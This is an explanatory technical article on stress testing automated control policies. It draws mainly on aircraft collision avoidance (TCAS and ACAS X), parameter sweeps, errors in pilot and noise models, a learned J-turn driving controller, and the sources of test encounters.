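# Stress testing control policies: choosing extreme scenarios and deciding which failures to design against

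## What it means to stress test a policy

Stress testing an automated decision-making system means running the finished system in many simulated versions of its environment, some of them extreme, to find out where it fails. The test examines the system's policy, which is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next. Some policies come from machine learning or numerical optimisation, and engineers wrote some older ones by hand. Aircraft collision avoidance has an unusually full public record of such testing because regulators expect to see the results before they approve a system for airliners.

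### The head-on encounter

The textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022) uses a simplified version of the aviation problem. An intruder aircraft approaches head on at a constant closing speed. Once a second, the policy picks one of three advisories for its own aircraft: nothing, climb at 5 m/s, or descend at 5 m/s. The choice depends on that aircraft's vertical rate, its altitude relative to the intruder, the previous advisory, and the seconds left until the two aircraft meet.

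*Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, the problem's online specification, defines the dynamics and the penalties. The aircraft can change its vertical rate by at most 1 m/s each second. Over the same second it also undergoes a random acceleration of −2, 0 or +2 m/s², with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so one second of disturbance can undo two seconds of manoeuvring. A run incurs a penalty of 1 if the intruder is within 50 m when the clock reaches zero, and 0.01 for each change of advisory. One collision therefore counts as much as a hundred changes of advisory, and an optimised policy will have a slightly higher collision risk in exchange for fewer changes.

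A designer could also write a policy by hand. The textbook's simple rule waits until the aircraft are within 50 m of each other in altitude and less than 30 seconds apart, then orders a climb if its own aircraft is the higher one and a descent otherwise. The rule ignores vertical rate. An aircraft 120 m below the intruder and climbing at 5 m/s with 24 seconds left is on course to hit it, but the rule issues no advisory until about nine seconds remain. By then, even without random disturbances, the aircraft can get only about 40 m clear, which counts as a collision. In simulation, the optimised policy was far safer than this rule and issued advisories about as often.

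Finding that optimised policy requires a mathematical frame, the Markov decision process. Its parts, as the textbook's chapter *Exact Solution Methods* defines them, are a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition model T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state, and a reward R(s, a). The "Markov" part is the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. (This is why the previous advisory has to be part of the state: the penalty for changing it depends on it.) A policy π is then a function from states to actions. Dynamic programming finds the best one by working backwards from the moment the aircraft meet. The value of each final state is known, so the value of a state one second earlier is

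U(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) U(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states, and the calculation repeats until it reaches the start of the encounter. T appears at every step. "Optimal" here means optimal in a world that moves according to T.

Running the policy once produces a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …). Its probability is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of every transition that follows. To measure performance, a designer scores each trajectory with some function f_traj and takes the average:

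f(π) = E[f_traj(τ)].

If f_traj is 1 for a trajectory that ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, f(π) is the probability of collision. If f_traj counts changes of advisory, f(π) is the expected number of changes. A designer worried about bad outcomes could look at the worst 5% of trajectories instead of averaging over all of them.

A failure is a run in which the system violates its stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) writes the requirement for real aircraft as a formula over the whole run. Two aircraft may never be both less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically. A violation is called a near mid-air collision, or NMAC. Fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision, according to an estimate cited in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss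 and colleagues, 2025), but NMACs are much easier to simulate because the aircraft can be treated as points. The standard safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it, so lower is better.

A scenario is one test case, made up of a starting state and everything the environment does afterwards. A disturbance is anything in the scenario that the policy does not control, such as sensor noise, a gust or another pilot's manoeuvre.

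### TCAS and ACAS X

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance are both small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then issues the mildest advisory that achieves the required gap. Katz and colleagues report estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and both crews comply. But the rules are hard to modify. Kochenderfer (2010), in a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, described logic built up by hand over many years, some of it based on rules whose justification had disappeared.

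TCAS's successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Engineers define a Markov decision process much like the textbook one and solve it on the ground with dynamic programming. The resulting table lists the expected penalty for every advisory in every state. In flight, the system averages these penalties over the uncertainty in the aircraft's positions and chooses the advisory with the lowest average penalty. TCAS and ACAS X are both policies in the sense used here, and both rely on assumptions about how pilots and aircraft behave.

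That picture can be wrong, as it was over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, following an air traffic controller, and the second obeyed TCAS and descended too. TCAS did not reverse its advice. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) argue in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that telling the second crew to climb would have prevented the collision. Engineers later added a rule for that situation, but the article argues that making the logic robust in general required a new design.

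### The model for planning and the model for testing

The planning model is the one used to optimise or train a policy, and the evaluation model is the one used to test the finished policy. The same model can be used for both, but then the test will miss every mistake in it.

In a teaching example from the 2012 article, the planning model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. The optimised policy then issues no advisory when fewer than five seconds remain, since in that model such a late advisory could not help and would still incur a penalty. Real pilots sometimes react sooner, and a late advisory might save them. Simulating the policy with five-second pilots would never reveal this flaw, because it only matters when pilots respond faster. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* notes more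 generally that earlier versions of the logic were optimised on the assumption that pilots respond to every alert in one fixed way, and that departures from this in flight can degrade safety.

An obvious remedy is to put everything into the planning model, but the first obstacle is the model's size. The vertical logic of ACAS X reduces all the horizontal geometry of an encounter to a single variable, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and Kochenderfer and colleagues still put the number of states at up to 10 million. That was manageable, as the optimisation took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. But adding one more variable with only twenty possible values would increase the number of states to as many as 200 million.

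The textbook gives more weight to a different reason, overfitting. An optimiser exploits any regularity in its model, true or false, so each added detail is another thing the policy can come to depend on. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray hold that simple planning models are often more robust when the evaluation model changes. This seems a reasonable rule of thumb, but simplicity alone does not protect a policy. The fixed five-second delay that caused the problem is about as simple as a pilot model can be, and the designers of ACAS X dealt with it by adding a little complexity, a probability distribution over response delays. Leaving details out can also cause problems. In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but 38% more on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, a procedure the planning model did not explicitly include.

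Neither obstacle applies to the evaluation model, because a computer only has to run it forward, not solve it, and no policy is fitted to it. It can therefore be as complex as the designers can justify with evidence, and can include continuous motion, realistic sensors and varied pilots. A detailed model built on guesswork is no better a test than a crude one. For ACAS X, the evidence came partly from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, which researchers used to build statistical models of how aircraft behave near one another.

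### Stress testing, and a claim about design

Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray say that evaluating a policy on a variety of evaluation models is sometimes called stress testing, especially when the range includes fairly extreme scenarios. Their example is two aircraft converging at climb rates so high that they may be physically unachievable. They write that knowing which categories of scenario lead to failure can be useful during design, "even if we choose not to optimize the behavior of the system" for those scenarios because they seem unrealistic.

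The textbook says that failures are useful to a designer even if they cannot happen or nobody intends to fix them by optimisation, but it supports this with only one sentence and no worked case. A few pages later, the same chapter treats implausible failures quite differently. It says that if the most likely failure a search can find is extremely implausible, the designers can feel more confident that the policy is safe. The chapter's remedies (stronger manoeuvres, a smaller penalty for changing the advisory, an aircraft that responds faster, a finer grid for the solver, or not deploying at all) are for failures that do merit concern.

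The two positions can both be right. An impossible scenario may be useless for estimating risk and still reveal why a policy fails. Suppose an aircraft using the textbook's hand-written rule is 1,000 m below an intruder, 20 seconds from collision, and climbing at 50 m/s. The rule issues no advisory until the last second. No airliner will fly that encounter, but the rule fails because it ignores vertical rate, which also causes the collision at an ordinary 5 m/s. The extreme version makes that cause very hard to miss. Whether real systems yield such lessons is an empirical question. If the claim is right, there should be design changes that trace back to failures nobody expected to see in flight, and some way to tell an instructive failure from a meaningless one.

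Aviation practice fits the definition fairly well. To stress test TCAS, engineers took pairs of trajectories recorded before TCAS existed and altered them until they went beyond anything in the radar data. The ACAS X team reused these tests. Elsewhere people use the term more loosely. The abstract of the JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) treats "stress testing" as another name for safety validation in general, and Moss's Stanford thesis applies it to searching for rare failures in simulation. The narrower sense is more useful because people use the neighbouring activities to answer different questions.

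### What stress testing is not

Estimating average performance means running the policy in the most faithful model available and computing f(π). In the textbook problem, 10,000 simulated encounters with the optimised policy produced three collisions, an estimate of 3 in 10,000. An average like this can hide a category of encounter in which the policy always fails. If that category makes up one encounter in 100,000, it adds only 0.1 in 10,000 to the collision probability, and there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 random runs will not include it. A stress test would simulate that category deliberately, but it cannot estimate average performance. A policy that collides in 40% of encounters at impossible climb rates might have any collision rate in service.

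Corso and colleagues define falsification as the search for a sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its requirement, with the system and the environment model otherwise fixed. One counterexample is enough, however strange it is and whatever other failures might exist. A stress test in the textbook's sense also varies the environment model, and its goal is to find a category of failures. The two overlap. Katz and colleagues count adaptive stress testing as a stress-testing technique, but it is closely related to falsification because it uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure.

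Formal verification tries to prove that no failure exists. Researchers have used it on small neural networks that compress the ACAS X tables, where a tool can check that the network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are level and the intruder is below. Stress testing cannot give this kind of guarantee. When the tester can only run a system and observe the result, proving that it has no failures could take an infinite number of runs. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how confident to be in a system when testing has found no failures.

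Proof is often infeasible for large systems because it must account for every possible execution, and its guarantee holds only under its assumptions. If a proof assumes a maximum climb rate for the intruder, it does not cover an intruder that climbs faster, and simulating that case is one of the few ways to learn what the policy would do.

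## Testing one policy in many environment models

The basic stress test is a parameter sweep. The tester freezes the policy, with no further training or optimisation, and varies one parameter of the environment, such as the aircraft's maximum acceleration. The range should include the value used in the planning model and extend beyond the expected values in both directions. At each value, the tester simulates many runs and computes a metric such as the probability of collision, then plots the metric against the parameter.

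The policy has to stay fixed throughout a sweep because the sweep is meant to show how that policy performs in environments its designers did not assume. Re-optimising it at every value would instead show how well a policy could perform in each environment.

Testing one policy in many environment models is simple enough to automate. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that wraps a simulator and lets the tester intervene without changing the trained policy. For example, the tester can change gravity or give a spacecraft a push when a run begins, and can add noise to a sensor reading at every time step.

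### The acceleration limit

*Policy Validation* varies the limit on vertical acceleration in the head-on encounter. The policy was optimised for the problem's usual limit of 1 m/s² and then evaluated at limits from 0 to 2 m/s². At 0.25 m/s², it performs poorly in some states because the aircraft takes longer to reach the commanded vertical rate. At 1.25 m/s², the policy is only slightly safer than at 1 m/s².

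A simple calculation that ignores random disturbances explains the lopsided result. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at the intruder's altitude and must climb 50 m to get clear, with an ordered climb rate of 5 m/s. It needs 12.5 seconds at the assumed acceleration limit and 12 seconds at 1.25 m/s². Even at 2 m/s² it needs 11.25 seconds, because the ordered climb rate is now the main limit. At 0.25 m/s² it needs 20 seconds. A policy based on a 12.5-second climb can delay its alert, and that delay may be fatal with the weaker aircraft.

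The textbook also maps collision probability over starting states, for level flight and for a climb of 5 m/s. The climbing aircraft shows why a map is useful. With 20 seconds left and an acceleration limit of 0.25 m/s², the strongest possible descent order stops the climb only after the aircraft has risen 50 m. With no order, it rises 100 m. So if it starts between 50 and 100 m below the intruder, it ends up within 50 m of it whatever the policy advises. With a limit of 1 m/s², the same aircraft could finish 50 m below its starting altitude, which gives it enough range to avoid ending up that close from any starting altitude.

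The shape of the curve matters as much as its height. A gradual decline usually means that the policy is still doing roughly the right thing with less margin, so the tester can estimate performance between the tested values and set an operating limit short of the point where performance becomes unacceptable. A sudden drop suggests that the system has crossed a threshold, either in the physics or in the policy's own rules. Estimating performance across the drop is unsafe, so it is better to test more values around it and replay individual runs from both sides.

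Two things can make a breakdown look gentle. The textbook plots collision probability on a logarithmic axis, where a steady slope means that risk is multiplying at every step. Averaging over starting states also smooths the curve. In the example above, collisions become unavoidable from one band of starting altitudes while aircraft elsewhere may hardly be affected, and the average combines both groups. With some parameters, the result at one value does not predict the result at the next. When Gross and colleagues tested a pair of trained Connect Four players, the second player won every game in which the first disc went into column 0, 3, 4 or 6 and lost all the others.

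### Errors in the noise model and the pilot model

Real collision avoidance logic faces the same problem. *Robustness of Optimized Collision Avoidance Logic to Modeling Errors* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and Radecki, 2010) tested how robust the optimised logic was to errors in its planning model. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) gave detailed results a few months later. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos optimised a forerunner of ACAS X for aircraft that undergo random vertical accelerations with a standard deviation of 8 ft/s². They then tested it with true standard deviations from 0 to 15 ft/s², simulating a million encounters for each value. The encounters began about 40 seconds before a likely collision.

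With no noise, both the optimised logic and TCAS alerted every time and prevented every near mid-air collision. As the noise grew, alerts at first became rarer because some aircraft drifted apart without help, but near mid-air collisions became more common. The optimised logic issued the fewest alerts when the true noise was 8 ft/s², the level it was designed for. It performed worse at higher noise levels, but still much better than TCAS throughout the range.

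The decline was gradual on average, and the pair checked for sharp drops that the average could mask. They computed the probability of a near mid-air collision from each of 8.7 million starting states, at noise levels of 0, 8 and 15 ft/s². As the noise increased, the dangerous region expanded and its edges blurred. They estimated that simulation would have taken 17 years at one minute per state, whereas dynamic programming took eight seconds. Dynamic programming works here because the policy is fixed. The calculation is the same backward recursion that finds an optimal policy, but without the maximisation and with the evaluation model's transition probabilities.

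They also did the reverse, holding the true noise at 8 ft/s² and re-optimising the logic for assumed values from 0 to 15 ft/s². Assuming more noise led to more alerts and fewer near mid-air collisions, but raising the assumed noise above the true value added little safety. Each assumed value produces a different policy, so the results help in choosing a planning model but do not stress test any one design.

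A noise sweep can only vary numbers the model already contains. At every noise level in the first sweep, the aircraft's vertical accelerations were random and unrelated from one second to the next, as the planning model also assumed, but real aircraft level off, hold a climb and begin turns. To test this kind of error, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos replaced the whole model with the one built from radar recordings, which represents how sixteen variables, such as airspace class, aircraft category and airspeed, depend on each other. TCAS had about 113 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters in this model. The optimised logic had about 9 at the best noise setting they tried, with nearly the same number of alerts as TCAS.

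Beating TCAS is reassuring, but measuring how much the modelling error worsened performance requires a comparison with a policy optimised for the environment in question. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's study of pilot response allows this comparison, because they optimised three versions of the logic, one for each of three pilot models, and tested each version against all three models.

In the fixed model, the pilot always takes five seconds to follow a first advisory and three to follow a later one. The other two models replace these delays with probabilities. A pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory has a 1 in 6 chance of doing so each second, which gives an average delay of about five seconds. When the advisory changes, a pilot in the "forgetful" model (called linear in the study) who does not respond to the new one at once stops following any advisory until they respond.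 In the "persistent" model (called quadratic), a pilot who was following the old advisory tends to keep following it. Each combination ran on half a million encounters, and the table gives near mid-air collisions per 100,000.

| Pilot in the test | Logic built for forgetful pilots | Logic built for persistent pilots | Logic built for fixed delays | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | 7.2 | 7.9 | 14.0 | 26.9 |
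| Persistent | 6.5 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 20.6 |
| Fixed delays | 5.9 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 11.3 |

A designer who tested only with fixed delays would probably choose the logic built for fixed delays. In those tests it is as safe as any other, and it alerts in 11.5% of encounters, compared with about 13% for the others. But with forgetful pilots its collision rate is 142% higher, and with persistent pilots it is 61% higher.

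Those two percentages overstate the effect of using the wrong pilot model, since the forgetful pilot is harder to protect whatever the logic. Even the logic designed for that pilot does 23% worse with it than with fixed delays. It is fairer to compare logics within a row. In the first row, the logic built on the wrong pilot model has about twice the collision rate of the logic built on the right one. In the second row, its rate is about 40% higher. The standard errors average about 10% of the estimates, so these gaps are probably real, but most of the small differences between the two probabilistic versions are not. Both probabilistic versions perform well in every row, even though they make different assumptions about what pilots do when an advisory changes. Allowing for variation seems to have mattered more than getting its exact form right.

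### A learned controller for stunt driving

The designers already suspected that all the parameters discussed so far might matter. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) offers a more systematic way to choose parameters. It tests G-Maneuver, a learned policy for the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins 180° and continues forwards in the same direction of travel. The policy outputs a schedule of five phases, each with fixed steering and pedal commands, and the conditions for switching from one phase to the next. It was developed on dry asphalt with a single starting condition, and the approach had a reported success rate of 90.11%.

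The researchers began with the physical limits that the manoeuvre could exceed. For each limit, they asked how the car might exceed it, what measurement would reveal this, what control decision would cause it, and what condition would make that decision more likely. They then made that condition a test parameter. For example, tyres can supply only a certain total force, which shrinks as the road gets more slippery. Steering that demands more than this force makes the car slide, and such steering is more likely on a wet road, so they included weather as a parameter.

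| What goes wrong | How it comes about | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Too little or too much rotation | Switching phase too early or too late | Heading and speed thresholds, starting state |
| Tyres run out of grip | Steering harder than friction allows | Weather, road friction |
| Spin grows out of control | Rotation passes the controllable range | Speed threshold, steering input |
| Excessive roll | Weight shifts across the car | Speed threshold, road friction |

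The final grid had four kinds of weather and four waiting times between placing the car in the simulator and starting the manoeuvre. It also had four reverse speeds at which steering begins (6, 10, 14 and 18 m/s) and three changes of heading at which counter-steering begins (75°, 90° and 105°). To check the set-up, the researchers varied two things that should not affect the manoeuvre: whether it was day or night, and how long the simulation ran afterwards. Steering input appears in the analysis but not in the grid. The researchers ran every combination once, for a total of 1,152 trials.

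To pass, the car had to turn to within 10° of a full reversal and have nearly stopped spinning and sliding by the last half-second. The car met the first condition in 215 trials but failed the second in 20 of those, leaving 195 passes, or 16.9% of all trials. In more than half of all trials the car turned too little, including 299 in which it barely rotated.

Every trial that started 0.5 seconds after placement failed, whatever the weather, while longer waits gave pass rates between 17.0% and 27.1%. The likely cause of this sudden breakdown is that the car was still settling on its suspension. Reverse speed also had a large effect. At 10 m/s, every heading threshold had some passing trials, but at 14 m/s or more almost no trials passed. Only 4.9% of fog trials passed, but the cars in them were already rolling when the manoeuvre started, so fog may not be the cause. Rain had by far the lowest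 friction but a slightly higher pass rate than clear weather. The two checks gave the expected results, with pass rates of 16.8% by day and 17.0% at night.

The 16.9% pass rate, down from 90.11%, is not the policy's chance of success on a road, because the grid gives every combination equal weight. A quarter of the trials used the 0.5-second wait, which looks partly like an artefact of dropping a car into a simulator. Without those trials, the pass rate is 22.6%.

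A bigger difficulty is that the speed and heading thresholds are part of the policy's own schedule. Varying them means testing twelve related policies, so the headline figure mixes changes to the world with changes to the controller. The two can be roughly separated by holding the thresholds at one setting at a time. The pass rate over all the other conditions then ranged from 0% to 56.2%, depending on the setting. Even the best setting fell far short of 90%, which supports a weaker version of the researchers' main point, that success under training conditions is weak evidence of success under other conditions.

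The choice of metric could have reversed the findings. The test software's built-in score measured heading over the whole run and allowed an error of 25°. The best combination by that score was a reverse speed of 18 m/s with a heading threshold of 105°, with 54.2% success. Under the stricter test, no trial at that setting completed the reversal. The cars typically stopped at about 158° and coasted the rest of the way after the controller had handed over.

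The evaluation model can also be wrong. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper at low speed, in a region where the simulator predicted success, and both turned the car to within 10° of a full reversal. But the simulated car had reached sideways accelerations of up to about 4.9 g, which no tyre can manage on asphalt, and it rolled only about a tenth as much as the real car. Two of the four failure modes in the table concern those forces. The rotation results therefore deserve more trust than the grid's results for grip, which may include the odd result for rain.

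### Several parameters at once

The effect of one of the stunt controller's parameters can depend on the value of another, so sweeping each parameter separately would have been misleading. At a reverse speed of 6 m/s, the policy worked only with the earliest switch to counter-steering, at a heading of 75°, and failed completely with every later switch. At 10 m/s, a later switch helped. A tester who swept the heading threshold only at 6 m/s would rule out late switching and never test the best combinations in the grid.

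Two changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose the level aircraft in the textbook problem receives a climb advisory 22 seconds before meeting the intruder. If its acceleration limit falls from 1 to 0.25 m/s², it needs 20 seconds to get clear, so it escapes. If the limit stays at 1 m/s² but the pilot takes five seconds to react, it needs 17.5 seconds and still escapes. With both changes, it needs 25 seconds, which is too long. Sweeping each parameter separately would miss this failure.

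One shortcut is to apply every disturbance at once. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, did this with a learned policy that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter to hold a target airspeed. They tested the policy without retraining in four increasingly harsh settings. The harshest combined a different aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, noisier measurements, a longer delay before the controller's actions took effect, and a change of target speed partway through. The policy met its requirement in 100% of runs in the two mildest settings, 90% in the third, and 60% in the harshest. They also tested it with a shield, a filter that predicts the next airspeed with a margin of error and adjusts the throttle so that even the worst predicted case meets the requirement. With the shield, the policy met its requirement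 in 95% of runs in the harshest setting.

A composite test like this can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. Here the requirement changed along with the disturbances, from staying within 5% of the target speed for the last ten seconds to staying within 2% for the last five. Some of the 40% of runs that failed might have passed under the original rule. Scoring the same runs by both rules would show how many, and removing the disturbances one at a time would show which of them mattered. Each setting also had only 20 runs per controller, so a 60% success rate means 12 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%. The shield's advantage over the plain policy in the harshest setting is fairly convincing, but its advantage over a simpler shield, which succeeded in 75% of runs, is less so.

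The thorough alternative is a full grid, which tests every combination of parameter values, but each added parameter multiplies the number of settings. Six parameters at ten levels each make a million settings. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos needed about ten minutes of processor time to simulate a million encounters for one setting, so the grid would take 19 years at that rate. A thousand processors would cut this to a week, but two more parameters would raise it to nearly two years. Varying the six parameters one at a time, with the rest at their normal values, takes only 55 settings, and varying them in pairs as well brings the total to 1,270. Testing pairs would catch the 22-second example above, but not a failure that occurs only when three parameters differ from their normal values together.

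Designs that spread fewer runs over the whole space fall into two families. A factorial design tests every combination of a few chosen levels. With a low and a high value for each of six parameters, that is 64 settings. The results are easy to read because each setting can be compared with another that differs in just one parameter, and interactions show up directly. But a two-level design doesn't test the values in between. In the stunt grid, reverse speeds ranged from 6 to 18 m/s, so testing only the extremes would have missed 10 m/s, the only speed that worked at all three heading thresholds.

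A space-filling design spreads the runs across the middle of the parameter space as well as its edges. In a common version, the Latin hypercube, a tester with 100 runs divides each parameter's range into 100 slices and arranges the runs so that every slice of every parameter contains exactly one. This tries 100 values of each parameter, while the two-level factorial tries two. It also wastes fewer runs when some parameters turn out not to matter. Time of day and follow-on time had no effect on the stunt controller, so its 1,152 trials amounted to 192 distinct conditions, each run six times.

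Random sampling covers the space more crudely but can still be informative. Gross and colleagues applied random sideways and vertical forces to a simulated lunar lander controlled by a well-trained policy. It landed safely in most cases but was especially prone to fail when the push was down and to the right. Varying one force at a time, with the other at zero, would have missed this combination.

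When the runs are scattered at random, hardly any two of them differ in a single parameter, so the tester has to fit a statistical model to work out how each parameter affected the results. Random runs can also miss small regions where the policy fails. If failures occupy 1% of the space, it takes about 300 runs to bring the chance of missing them all down to 5%.

When little is known about a policy, it seems sensible to start with a space-filling design and then run a small factorial around any failures. Using earlier results to choose each run can reduce the number of runs further. Chandra Shekar and colleagues tried a search that began at the corners of their grid, probed the centre, and then traced the boundary between passes and failures. It used 631 of the 1,152 trials and found 181 of the 195 passes. The 14 it missed lay in two sparse pockets where every trial it sampled had failed.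 Missing a few isolated passes does little harm, but if a policy mostly works, the same search could miss an isolated pocket of failures.

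## Where extreme scenarios come from

In every sweep, someone has to choose what to vary and how far. For a collision avoidance system, the tester must also find encounters, meaning the paths two aircraft would fly if no system intervened. Kochenderfer and colleagues list four sources for ACAS X: recorded encounters, statistical models of the airspace, models of particular procedures, and models built for stress testing. Only the last is designed to produce extremes, and the other three matter here mainly because each leaves a different gap in coverage.

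### Recorded encounters

The first source is a collection of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS issued an alert. Testers replay the recorded flight paths with the new logic and compare its alerts with those of TCAS. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the recordings come from 21 busy terminal areas and cover normal operations, which makes them a good guide to nuisance alerts. Of the recorded alerts, 51% involved aircraft passing 500 ft apart vertically while the pilots kept each other in sight. Another 15% came from airport traffic patterns and 12% from approaches to parallel runways.

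Recordings of normal operations contain too few near mid-air collisions to measure safety. They also include only encounters in which TCAS alerted, so they omit dangerous encounters that TCAS missed and harmless ones in which only the new system would alert. The pilots had also heard the TCAS advisory, and if they followed it, replaying the encounter tests the new system on a flight path that TCAS helped to shape.

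### Statistical airspace models

An encounter model generates new encounters that resemble recorded ones. In *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe building the US model with data from more than 120 radars. A coarse filter picked out 5.2 million candidate pairs of aircraft, and stricter tests of proximity and data quality cut these to 943,386. The researchers then set aside pairs in which both aircraft were flying by visual rules without a controller's help, because a separate model covers them. They also removed 51,984 encounters in special-use airspace, 125,003 formation flights and 10,940 parallel approaches, which left 411,867 encounters.

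For each of these, they smoothed the radar tracks, estimated the aircraft's positions second by second, and sorted every quantity into bins. Vertical rate, for example, has nine bins, the highest starting at 3,000 ft/min. The model consists of tables of counts linked by a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others. The links stop the model from giving an aircraft a climb rate and a turn rate that real aircraft rarely combine. A second network gives the probability that each aircraft changes its vertical rate or turn rate from one second to the next.

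Generating an encounter means drawing from these tables in order, starting with an altitude band and then an airspace class. In the lowest band, 22,504 of 197,960 encounters were in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports, so the chance of drawing Class B there is about 11%. Later draws set the speeds, the manoeuvres and the distance between the aircraft at their closest approach. A simulator then works out each aircraft's path separately, and shifts and rotates the paths so that the aircraft reach the chosen positions at the same moment. The encounter usually runs from 40 seconds before the closest approach to 10 seconds after it.

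Models that generate aircraft encounters can produce an unlimited number of them, so they can support risk estimates that recordings cannot. EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022) compared ACAS X with TCAS on generated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours.

The model is weakest in its tails, the rare values at the ends of each distribution, partly because it has few examples there. Only 5,719 of the encounters happened above 29,000 ft, and the tables divide these further by speed, climb rate and other quantities. The researchers also discarded vertical rates above 5,000 ft/min as outliers, which would have removed any genuine ones. Transponders report altitude in steps of 100 ft, so the researchers smoothed the altitudes heavily. As a result, most of an abrupt change from level flight to a 3,000 ft/min climb would appear to take about half a minute.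 Within the top bin, from 3,000 to 5,000 ft/min, the model treats every rate as equally likely, although a climb at 3,100 ft/min is presumably much more common than one at 4,900.

Some combinations never occurred in the data, so the model adds one to every count to avoid ruling them out. For example, no encounter above 29,000 ft was in Class B, C or D airspace, because these classes surround airports and do not reach that high. The model still places about one in 1,900 of its high-altitude encounters there. This is harmless, but the same rule sets the probability of every manoeuvre missing from the data, by convention rather than from evidence.

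Kochenderfer and colleagues compared the finished model with the radar data on two features they had not built into it. Aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46% of the recorded encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 generated ones. Slow-closing encounters, in which the aircraft are already near each other 40 seconds before their closest approach, made up 0.34% of the recordings and 0.56% of the generated set. The researchers took both results as signs of realism. The first gap is small, but the model produces slow-closing encounters about 65% too often. It generated 56 where about 34 would be expected, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. This error matters because TCAS is known to perform worse in such encounters, and it appeared even though they are only moderately rare.

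The model also generates only two aircraft at a time. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory later extended it to three after finding that encounters with several aircraft were more common in the radar data than expected.

### Models of particular procedures

The encounter model leaves out parallel approaches, which are a common cause of alerts. Procedure-specific models fill such gaps. They start from a description of how a procedure should go, such as two aircraft approaching runways less than 4,300 ft apart, or one aircraft levelling off 1,000 ft from another. Testers vary the speeds, spacing and timing, and can add a pilot's blunder or a controller's error. In a parallel approach, for example, a pilot might turn towards the other runway a few seconds before landing. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that collecting enough real examples of these variations could take decades.

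The output shows whether the system raises no alerts when the procedure goes to plan and alerts in time when it does not. A system could easily do well on one of these by doing badly on the other, so testers need both kinds of run. The models cannot show how often blunders happen, because the tester put them there, and they contain only the mistakes that somebody thought to include.

### Encounters built to be hard

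The stress-testing encounters date from the development of TCAS. The Federal Aviation Administration's technical centre wrote the Fast-Time Encounter Generator, a program that produced large numbers of variations on real aircraft tracks. *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 6.04a* (Drumm, 1996) analysed about two million of the generated encounters. Chludzinski (1999) tested the next version on a similar number, and *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) used 8.4 million for the version after that.

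The generator sorts encounters into twenty classes by what the aircraft would do without TCAS. They would cross in altitude in classes 0 to 9 but not in classes 10 to 19. The geometry also varies within the classes. For example, one aircraft might level off while the other stays level, or both might level off. The program then varies the vertical rates, the accelerations and the planned vertical separation at the closest approach, over ranges that cover typical values and go somewhat beyond them. The hardest encounters had vertical rates of 5,000 ft/min, though 3,000 ft/min was sometimes enough to cause trouble.

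A rate of 5,000 ft/min leaves very little time. TCAS typically alerts 25 to 30 seconds before the closest approach. With the usual five-second delay and an acceleration of 0.25 g, an aircraft climbing at 5,000 ft/min that is told to descend would need about 15 seconds to stop climbing and would gain about 850 ft before it did. At 1,500 ft/min, the same response would take about 8 seconds and 165 ft.

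The generator makes encounters even harder by starting manoeuvres at the worst moment for TCAS, such as just as the aircraft cross the alert threshold. TCAS then bases its advice on a flight path that is about to change. Drumm found that late manoeuvres caused many of the remaining failures, especially when they went against the advisory. TCAS also performed poorly in level-offs with less than 1,000 ft of planned separation.

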